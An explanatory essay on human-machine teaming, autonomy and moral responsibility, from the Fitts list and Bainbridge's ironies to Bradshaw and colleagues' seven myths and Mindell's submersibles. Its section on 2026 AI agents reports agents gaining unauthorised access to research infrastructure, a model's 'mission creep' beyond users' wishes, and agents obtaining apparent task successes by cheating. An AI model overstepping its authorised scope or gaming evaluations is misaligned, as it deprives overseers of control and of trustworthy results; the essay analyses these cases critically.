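# Human-machine teaming, machine agency and moral responsibility

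## What is human-machine teaming, and what do autonomy, agency and responsibility mean in it?

Human-machine teaming means designing and running work so that people and machines depend on each other's actions to do a shared task. Airline pilots work this way with their autopilots, chemical plant operators with the computers that regulate the process, and ships' crews with the robots they steer along the seabed. Since the 1980s, a number of engineers, psychologists and historians have argued that even machines sold as "autonomous" are parts of such arrangements, and that designers should build and judge the arrangement as a whole. The argument was at first about engineering, but it also has a moral side, because when people and machines do the work jointly, it may be hard to attribute a resulting harm to any one of them.

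In the late 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were developing a laboratory system that let the operator of a mechanical arm, such as one on an undersea vehicle controlled from a ship above, hand parts of a job to a computer. In one example, the job is to take a nut off a bolt. The operator guides the arm onto the nut, presses a button to record the position, and sets the strength of the grip. The computer then closes the gripper, gives it half a turn and pulls outward. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on its thread, so the computer moves the arm back, opens the gripper and starts again. Otherwise, the nut is free and control returns to the operator, who can also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

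The operator, the computer and the programmers all played a part in removing the nut. The operator chose the nut and set the grip and the force threshold, but did not guide the repeated turning. The computer ran the loop and stopped it at the right moment, although it "decided" to stop by comparing a force reading with a number the operator had entered. The programmers had written the commands. If it was the wrong nut and something broke loose, an engineer could reconstruct what each component did, second by second, but the ship's owner would still not know whom to blame.

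### From dividing the work to studying the whole

Early research on such systems asked how to divide the labour. In 1951 ten researchers under the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines better at applying force quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once. The natural way to use the list is to give each task to whichever does it better. According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, the list has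 lasted through the entire history of the field that grew up around it.

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, found that people now think machines surpass humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts's 1951 list had assigned to humans. They add that some of these reversals were anticipated in the 1951 report. A designer who allocates work by comparing abilities must therefore keep moving work from people to machines as machines improve.

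In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) replaced the two columns with a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and notifies the person in time to stop it. At level 10, it does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and notifies the person only if it decides they should know. If the operator has looked away and does not respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

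Under this wording, the nut-and-bolt routine ranks near the bottom of the scale because the operator planned every step, even though no one guided the turning by hand. Researchers later disputed whether a single number can describe a working arrangement, most sharply in a 2013 critique by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues.

By the early 1980s, a more immediate worry was how automation affected the operators who remained. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly monitoring the automatic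 system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over is hard partly because manual skill decays without use. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may be a novice again when the alarm sounds, when something is already wrong and the plant needs better than average handling. Someone who must take control suddenly has also had no time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this.

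Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms can do this monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Managers may require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A well-designed controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to make those decisions better than a person does. The operator can judge at most whether the results look acceptable.

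Studies already supported the decay of skill and the limits of vigilance in 1983, but she presented her warning that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those who had once run the plant by hand only as a concern. She was not against automation. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and where nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She criticized the Fitts approach for ignoring how person and computer fit together and how the person stays skilled and motivated. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her term to the remedies themselves. It argues that training, procedures and automation often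 treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of these remedies would work without it.

In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods made the more radical proposal to treat person and machine together as one system that thinks and acts. Their paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), contrasted this approach with older studies of people and machines, which had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side. In 1985, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* illustrated what this changes with an imaginary computer consultant of a kind then in fashion. The user types in the data the program requests, then accepts or rejects the diagnosis it offers. Its builders call it a success if the diagnoses are usually right. Woods pointed out that they have also unintentionally designed a job for the user, who must fetch data for the machine,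 with an interface built to help with that, and filter out its bad answers, with little or no help.

Woods quoted a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program does the whole job itself but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to fix them does not know why the program placed anything where it did, so must rethink the problem from the beginning. The program would get a nearly perfect score if tested alone. Woods wanted to test instead whether person and machine together do better than either could alone. Designers cannot assume that they will. He and Robert Sorkin modelled an automated alarm followed by a human decision, and found that the pair could perform worse than the alarm by itself, depending on how readily the alarm went off and how busy the person was.

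The formal definitions came later, in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations* (2005) and its companion on patterns (2006). As Sanderson (2017) reports in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, a cognitive system is one "capable of anti-entropic behavior", which means roughly that it can hold its course against disturbance. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines it more simply as a system that can control what it does, and counts most living organisms and some machines as cognitive systems. A joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. The operator on the ship, the computer, the arm and the dive checklist form one. Researchers in this tradition hold that nobody can understand such work by studying the people, the equipment and the surroundings separately and adding up the results.

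The definition of a joint cognitive system is broad enough to include a nurse with a paper chart, so we can't infer from a machine's membership in one whether it is a colleague or a tool. Current definitions of human-AI teaming haven't settled that either. Hughes and Habli (2026) complain about this in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, after sorting 53 experimental papers into five quite different kinds of team.

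### Two meanings of autonomy, two of agency

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "autonomous". Engineers call a robot autonomous when it can do complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human in the loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that moral philosophers use the word for someone who can control their own behaviour and acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own.

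Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A submersible that maps a trench for a week with no contact from the surface has a lot of the engineer's kind, but we needn't suppose that it has its own reasons for mapping. A deckhand who follows radio instructions minute by minute has almost none of the engineer's kind, yet can refuse an order that would drown a diver. Both kinds come in degrees, which makes them easy to confuse. A listener who hears that "the vehicle was operating autonomously" may conclude that the vehicle chose what it did, and then that nobody else chose it.

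"Agency" also has two senses. Functional agency is the capacity to pursue goals and adjust to circumstances. A system with this capacity is close to what Woods called a cognitive system, which uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. The nut-removing computer has a little functional agency, and a modern autopilot has much more. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons, in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. An observer can establish functional agency by watching how a system behaves when conditions change. Moral agency is harder to establish because philosophers disagree about whether it requires rationality, emotion, intention or free will. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agreed that the computers of the time were not moral agents in any sense that would let people hold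 them responsible.

Some authors use the terms differently. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed counting a machine as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive at a suitable level of description. Their model was the dog, which an owner corrects for damaging property but does not consider morally responsible. In the terms used above, they were describing functional agents whose actions have moral consequences.

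### When is someone morally responsible?

Being morally responsible for an outcome means being an appropriate target of praise, blame or a demand to answer for it. Philosophers argue over the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds at least three conditions in most accounts, and machines complicate each of them. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. They must have known, or been able to know, what their action might lead to. And they must have been free to act otherwise.

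When many people have worked on a system, it is hard to trace what each contributed to a harm. Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the case and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, since perhaps no one's negligence would have been fatal without the others'. The difficulty of identifying the responsible people does not show that there were none, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

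People's knowledge suffers when they cannot see what a machine is doing or assume that it has more information than they do. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the aircraft for an attacking warplane. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system had given its crew information they lacked. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, and what they can reasonably be expected to know depends partly on how familiar the technology has become. An early programmer whose self-copying code spread out of control could claim with some justification not to have expected it, but no programmer could claim that today.

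Freedom to act is the most contested condition because it raises the dispute about free will, but automation affects it in ordinary ways. Where computers issue decisions on benefits or speeding tickets, the official at the counter may be unable to change them, and much of the discretion has moved to the managers and programmers who turned the law into code. Woods described a subtler case that he called a double-bind of responsibility and authority. The user of a decision aid is responsible for the outcome and has the formal authority, and so on paper the freedom, to overrule the machine. But if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, the user may never overrule it, whatever the circumstances.

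All three conditions concern backward-looking responsibility, or blame after the event. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something, such as the operator's duty to watch the arm or the shipowner's duty to train the operator. An organisation can assign such duties at will, but it cannot make blame fair by assigning it. This difference was already visible in control rooms in 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Someone in such a job has a forward-looking duty for the whole plant. But if the plant fails in a way that the operator could neither have noticed nor corrected, the first two conditions are not met and blame would be unfair. The question is then whether whoever designed the job had a duty to give the operator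 the means of doing it.

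## What did Bradshaw and colleagues say is wrong with the idea of an autonomous system?

In 2013 four researchers in the United States argued that the phrase "autonomous system" misleads the people who design, buy and command such machines. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. David Woods, who had helped to start the study of joint cognitive systems thirty years earlier, was at Ohio State University. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, listed seven beliefs that they considered false. The title alludes to the seven deadly sins, because they thought that holding one of these beliefs leads people into others:

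1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component, or "widget", that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Systems called autonomous really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy, once achieved, ends the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. More autonomous machines are simple substitutes for human ability, or multipliers of it.
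7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The essay argues from definitions, cases and earlier research, and reports no new experiment. Some of its replies to the seven myths depend on what machines could do in 2013, while the rest would hold however capable machines became.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy, and Bradshaw and colleagues found that engineers themselves use the word in two senses. The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when a country grants a province autonomous status. Neither guarantees the other, since a region may run its own affairs and still be unable to feed itself, and a machine may be able to do a job without having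 permission to do it.

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them. A failure would have been very costly and the engineers did not fully trust the rovers' software, so a sizeable team on Earth directed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine act freely in a situation it can't handle. Bradshaw and colleagues plotted both errors on a figure with self-sufficiency along one axis and self-directedness along the other, shown here as a table.

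| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act where it cannot cope | Not well understood: the machine acts ably by itself, but people cannot follow what it is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people must do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do the work, but people or policies prevent it |

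Each corner is labeled with a problem. Designers usually start at the lower left, with a machine that needs a lot of attention, and want to reduce its operators' workload. Bradshaw and colleagues advise them to move up the diagonal, raising capability and permission together. The right balance depends on the circumstances. A rover that can safely be left to act on its own on flat sand may need close direction at the rim of a crater.

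The upper right corner differs from the rest because moving the machine along either axis does not solve the problem there. Operators may be right to trust a very capable machine to act on its own and still work badly with it, because they cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Woods called this "strong silent automation". It is worse if the machine also fails to respond to direction when something goes wrong. A simple machine under close control can be baffling too, so understandability is a third dimension, but Bradshaw and colleagues thought it mattered most where machines do the most by themselves. Johnson was already developing coactive design, a design method based on the need for people and machines to observe, predict and direct one another.

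While discussing the rovers, Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that "only people are held responsible for consequences" and that "only people decide on how authority is delegated to automata." They cited a book by Woods and Erik Hollnagel for both claims but did not argue for them at that point. It is unclear from the wording whether they were describing how institutions behave or saying what would be fair. The claims do show that they understood the vertical axis of their figure as something that people grant and withdraw.

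### Why they rejected levels of autonomy

If autonomy has two dimensions, it is hard to measure on a single scale. Suppose we score machines from 0 to 10 on self-sufficiency and on self-directedness. A closely managed rover might score 8 on the first and 2 on the second, while a crude machine left to itself might score 2 and 8. One machine is clearly more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on both dimensions and higher on one. Neither machine here does, so any scale that ranks them depends on an unstated decision about how much each dimension counts.

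Such scales had nonetheless become popular with military planners, who tried many times to turn ideas from the 1970s, including Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, into roadmaps for development. An official report that criticized this practice prompted the 2013 essay. The report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), was the work of a Defense Science Board task force that advised the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had paid for, and recommended that the department abandon the levels.

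The task force had two main complaints about the levels. They directed attention to the computer rather than to how it and its operator achieved something together, and they implied that designers could build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can divide the work between people and computer differently. A drone might hold its altitude unaided while one person steers its camera and another approves each change of route. The drone is then operating at several levels at once, so it makes little sense to assign it a single one.

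Instead of using levels, the task force proposed that designers ask which decisions each person in the chain of command makes and which the computer makes, how that division changes between phases of the mission, and what the design gives up in return for its benefits. One such trade-off is between optimality and resilience, because software tuned to give precise results in situations its designers understood may fail abruptly in others.

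Bradshaw and colleagues quoted the task force at length and added their own objections. They argued that levels of autonomy make different kinds of work, such as reasoning, acting and coordinating with others, look interchangeable, and lead people to picture simultaneous activities as a sequence. The levels describe how duties are divided, so they leave out teamwork, in which each member also supports and improves the work of the others. They also don't require a machine to be understandable, and they give software engineers little guidance on what to build.

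These criticisms are not equally damaging. The complaint about guidance would count against almost any classification, including the authors' own figure, which does not tell an engineer what to build either. The task force itself said that people had "often incorrectly interpreted" Sheridan's levels, so it was objecting to the use of the scale as a roadmap. Much of the original scale concerns permission. It is still valid to order permissions for one function at one moment, and an operator needs to know where a machine stands in that order. But it does not follow that a machine further up the scale is more advanced.

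The two groups also disagreed more than the essay suggests. The task force rejected dividing autonomy into steps but still described it as a single continuum, from complete human control to distant supervision of a computer that performs many functions. Bradshaw and colleagues rejected the continuum as well. The report was also not wholly independent support for their position, since it cited Woods and Hollnagel's book for its claim that current designs could be brittle.

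The task force behind the report had instructions to find ways for the military to use autonomy "more aggressively", and it concluded that commanders were underusing proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, path planning and automatic return to base after a loss of communications. It blamed poor design, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust. In the terms of the 2013 figure, this was widespread under-reliance. But the military had also met failures of the other sort, and the task force linked friendly-fire deaths to new failure modes in more autonomous platforms.

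### Can anything be autonomous?

The argument that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation refutes both the third and fourth myths. A thermostat is highly self-sufficient and self-directed as long as its task is to regulate the temperature of an ordinary house. If someone mounts it outdoors in Antarctica, it will fail even though its parts haven't changed. Its autonomy is therefore not a component, like its sensor, that engineers can remove and install elsewhere.

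The same is true of people. A US Navy SEAL, a member of a special operations force, is about as autonomous as a worker can be in the ordinary sense, but he depends on his teammates for jobs no individual could do, and his team depends on the wider mission and on nearby units. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude from such cases that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation.

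This conclusion is hard to dispute, and may be uninformative for that reason. A thermostat, a Mars rover and a SEAL all fail the test of full autonomy, so a navy cannot use the test to work out which of two mine-hunting vehicles will need a crew standing by. Few people who call a system autonomous are claiming that it can do everything. An engineer who calls a submersible autonomous usually means that it will finish its survey without a pilot.

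The best reply is that if no machine is autonomous without qualification, a seller has to specify the task, the conditions, the duration and the help the machine will still need. Buyers can then compare vehicles on those terms. Bradshaw and colleagues were worried about officials who skip this step, approve a system because it performed very well within its limits, and discover those limits in use. Even the Defense Science Board had trouble avoiding this habit. It warned against treating autonomy as a widget, then recommended software projects that separate "autonomy from the vehicle". Software can be separated from a vehicle, but whether it can then do a job alone depends on the vehicle it is moved to and the job it is given.

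A further step in the argument is more doubtful, because even if no machine copes with everything, it does not follow that people must take part in what a particular machine is doing now. The board stated that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is true only because the phrase is broad enough to cover both the rovers, with their team of engineers, and a thermostat that a householder set last winter. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves accept that minimising human involvement can make sense, for instance in some manufacturing jobs. Finding out how much a particular machine needs people requires studying it at work.

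### What happens to the people's work

The last three myths concern the hope that better machines will make people unnecessary, or at least leave them a simpler version of the same work. NASA had good reason to design the Remote Agent, software for directing distant spacecraft, to run without people in the loop, since radio signals took too long to make the round trip in an emergency. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, researchers then pursued complete independence as a goal in its own right, mostly to save on salaries. The US Navy started one programme because it believed more autonomous machines would allow smaller crews on large ships.

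Bradshaw and colleagues ask readers to imagine a coworker who does everything perfectly alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. In a fast-moving job with shifting goals, such a person would be a liability. They add that military drones, planetary rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster robots had all involved skilled people in crucial roles, who more than made up for the machines' limits. This evidence is weaker than their conclusion, because we would equally expect people to be present in 2013 if they were filling gaps that later machines would close. They also wrote that joint efforts "were—or should have been" part of the plan for these missions, which mixes an observation with a recommendation.

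They had more research to draw on for the substitution myth, Woods and Klaus Christoffersen's name for the assumption that a machine can take over one activity without changing the rest of the system. Designers who followed Fitts's list divided the tasks in advance, while later designers let the division change from moment to moment according to who was available. Both approaches assumed that a task stays the same whether a person or a machine does it. But a household robot that does a chore "on its own" leaves its owner with the new job of setting its goals, monitoring it and correcting it. A person who writes on a computer needs different skills from one who writes with a pencil, and has a new problem when the power fails. In each case the machine has changed the person's task, though onlookers who see faster work conclude that it has multiplied the person's ability.

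A table in the essay shows these effects by comparing promised benefits with actual experience, and it draws on a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings. Designers promise to direct a person's limited attention to the right answer, but the person ends up with more to track. They also promise that people will need to know less, but people need new knowledge and may lack the context to make decisions because the machine has kept them out of the loop. If designers respond with more automation of the same kind, they add another clumsy layer.

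Even successful automation may not reduce people's workload. Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems holds that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", so that people exploit any improvement to work harder, faster or on more complicated things. It is nearly impossible to refute as a universal law, because a defender can always say that a system with slack has not been stretched yet. It is more useful as an expectation about where the gains will go. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from OpenAI, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four AI agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example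 by writing and running code. The researchers evidently used the agents to take on more work in parallel, as the law predicts, but the figures do not show whether their days became harder.

Staff at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence and pointed out that a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The difference fits Bradshaw and colleagues' argument against treating automation as a simple multiplier. METR's findings also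 count against the view that automation brings no net benefit, since it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders cannot check either number properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

The seventh myth is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues name nobody who holds the second claim, and the table of mixed results would refute it even if only half the entries were right. They answer the first, more interesting claim by saying that full autonomy is "barely possible", relying on the argument about the thermostat and the SEAL.

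### A forecast about people and machines

Much of the essay would be true even of a perfect machine. Two of its points, that a capable machine may lack permission and that competence is relative to a task, are conceptual. The claims about workload and coordination are empirical, and some might not hold for a well-designed machine. The authors also predicted that a "fundamental asymmetry" between people and machines would remain "for the foreseeable future". They wrote that even the brightest machines would be limited in the generality of their reasoning, adaptability, social skill and senses, if not in depth, and that tasks requiring sophisticated judgement could not pass to machines at all.

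By late 2026, the part about generality was out of date. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a single new model that builds valuation workbooks, drafts investment memos and completes legal assignments, though the test scores come from the company itself. A 2013 machine that was good at one of these tasks could not have attempted the others.

The part about judgement has held up better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest tests, which included tasks without a clear-cut answer. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable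 Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for employees. These results come from one month in a fast-changing field, so they cannot show what machines will never do.

The main conclusion Bradshaw and colleagues draw would hold even if people and machines had the same abilities. The members of a SEAL team are all human and have broadly similar abilities, but they still depend on one another and have to coordinate. If machines came to match people at everything, there would be less reason to give a particular job to a person, but in any job that involved both, each would still need to understand what the other was doing.

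### Where the AI agents of 2026 belong on the figure

AI agents have moved far to the right on the horizontal axis. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the length of task at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours, down from 14.5 before METR corrected an error. It gives the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. A notice added in May 2026 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

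A time horizon measures an agent's self-sufficiency at one class of tasks under one set of conditions, which is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues said about the thermostat. The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Agents usually finish much faster when they succeed, so METR explicitly rejects the reading that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier, and agents do worse on messy work.

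The trend is also more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error in those times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

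AI agents are also improving at real work, though their results there are less impressive. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Naam argues from data of this kind, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Agents could still be improving even if he is right.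 Because their success varies so much by task, a single dot for "AI agents" on the horizontal axis would hide most of what a manager needs to know.

Agents are harder to place on the vertical axis. People have given them more freedom by letting them run for long stretches, many at a time, but some agents have taken freedom that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents being tested on computer security gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to a company report publicised in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Less dramatic overreach also occurs in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is prone to "mission creep", going beyond what its users wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and some of the behaviour may come from misunderstood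 instructions. Because of the more serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing and restricted what their most capable models may do.

The 2013 figure does not handle these cases well. Bradshaw and colleagues define self-directedness as freedom from outside control, but their explanation of the figure's corners treats it as permission that people extend or limit. This made no difference for the rovers, which had exactly as much freedom as NASA allowed them. The Defense Science Board made the same assumption when it reassured commanders that the software of an autonomous system "embodies the designed limits" on what the computer may decide. But an agent that exceeds its authorised scope has little permission and, for a time, a lot of freedom. It belongs at the lower right of the figure if self-directedness means permission, but at the upper right if judged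 by its conduct. "Under-reliance" is the wrong label, since its developers were not being too cautious. "Over-trust" does not obviously fit either, because Bradshaw and colleagues reserve it for a machine in a situation beyond its capabilities, and this agent was, if anything, more capable than its developers had allowed for.

A defender of the figure could say that staying within bounds is part of the task. An agent that oversteps then cannot do the whole task unaided, so it is low in self-sufficiency and its developers did over-trust it. This is consistent with the essay, which treats competence as relative to the job. But self-sufficiency would then have to include restraint, and METR's horizons capture restraint only to the extent that reviewers reject successes an agent obtained by cheating. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent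 of the apparent successes illegitimate.

It seems simpler to record the permission that people grant a machine separately from the freedom it actually exercises. The distinction matters when a developer pauses a capable agent. The original figure shows the pause as a move towards under-reliance, which implies that the developer should restore the agent's freedom as soon as its abilities justify it. But if the developer paused the agent because it ignored its limits, greater ability is no reason to end the pause and may be a reason to prolong it.

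## What did Mindell conclude from submersibles, spacecraft and drones, and was he right about driverless cars?

Two years after Bradshaw and colleagues' essay on the seven myths, which argued largely from definitions, David Mindell reached a similar conclusion from the historical record. Mindell, an engineer and historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on undersea robots for some 25 years. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) combined that experience with interviews and historical research to describe how people work with machines in the deep sea, in the air and in space. "There are 40 years' worth of examples," he said in MIT News' *Robots and us*.

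Mindell chose extreme environments because people cannot survive there unaided and so had to adopt robots earlier than elsewhere. He expected cars and health care to follow the same course later. His main finding, in the opening chapter, *Human, Remote, Autonomous* (2015), is that as robots leave the laboratory for places where lives and resources are at stake, "we tend to add more human approvals and interventions to govern their autonomy."

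Mindell contrasted this finding with three beliefs that he called myths. The first, linear progress, is that vehicles evolve from carrying people, to being controlled remotely, to operating without people. The second, replacement, is that machines take over human jobs one for one. His counterexample is the railway, which people first imagined as an iron horse. It was a poor substitute for a horse, and succeeded when people learned to do new things with it. The third, full autonomy, is that robots can operate entirely on their own. Bradshaw and colleagues had already rejected versions of the second and third myths. Mindell's cases bear most directly on the first, which is a claim about history.

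### Submersibles that stayed in touch

In 1988 Mindell looked for a job at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Oceanographers there already had *Alvin*, a submarine that carried three people to the seabed. The laboratory was developing *Jason*, a robot the size of a small car that hung from a ship on a fibre-optic cable. Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from the book, compares *Jason* to a telescope, "something you looked through". Its onboard computer did little more than switch lights, instruments and thrusters on and off, and *Jason* depended on a computer on the ship even to hold a constant depth. A pilot, an engineer and a navigator worked in a darkened control room, which had space for ten or twenty others who discussed what the cameras showed.

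In 1997 Mindell compared the two ways of visiting the seabed. Through the window of a small navy submarine he saw the cargo of a ship that had sunk in the Mediterranean in the first century BCE. The robot *Jason* then surveyed the site in lines a metre apart. The map showed a crescent in the sand, a few centimetres high, that marked the buried hull. Mindell had not noticed it from the window. An archaeologist on board said the team had done in four hours what had taken him seven years at his last site. Mindell found the dive more moving, but the robot's operators learned more, and they were doing a kind of archaeology that no diver had done.

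He and his colleagues assumed that the next step was a vehicle with no cable and no operator. Engineers did build vehicles without cables, but then gave them acoustic links to the ship. In a 2015 talk at Google, Mindell explained why, using the example of James Kinsey, a younger engineer at the laboratory. Kinsey had planned to program vehicles to follow faint traces in the water to the hot springs they came from. He came to doubt the plan because exploration is a poorly defined task, and any program would contain assumptions that might fail in a new place. Also, if such a vehicle suddenly headed southwest, the people on the ship could not tell whether it had broken down or made a decision.

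Even the vehicles that worked out of contact did so for limited periods. The three Remus 6000 robots that found the wreck of Air France flight 447 took turns returning to the ship, where engineers downloaded their data, charged their batteries and gave them new search plans. After five days of rock and smooth seabed, the engineers recognised a debris field in the sonar images and sent the robots back to photograph it. Woods Hole's newer hybrid vehicles can switch between remote and autonomous operation. These examples are good evidence against linear progress, at least for undersea research. As communication improved, engineers had less reason to build vehicles that could operate without it.

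### A computer that gave the astronauts more to do

The engineers who designed the Apollo guidance computer in the 1960s imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The crews ended up handling many critical functions, including the landings, partly because of feedback from the astronauts.

Mindell found that Neil Armstrong landed Apollo 11 with the computer still running. In the popular story, Armstrong turns it off at the last minute and lands by hand to avoid a crater, but he had only switched it to a less automated mode. In the more automated mode, the computer flew towards a landing point that Armstrong could move like a cursor. In the mode he switched to, he controlled the craft's orientation with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch at his left, and the computer carried out his commands. Soviet spacecraft of the time had analog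 computers and left their crews much less discretion. In Mindell's view, the Americans used their more advanced computer to give astronauts "true control over the landing".

The Mars rovers are a harder test, because a signal may take twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer them by hand. The rovers have some autonomous features, but scientists on Earth still do the geology. They spread large paper maps on the floor or a table to explore the landscape together, and come to feel that they are on Mars.

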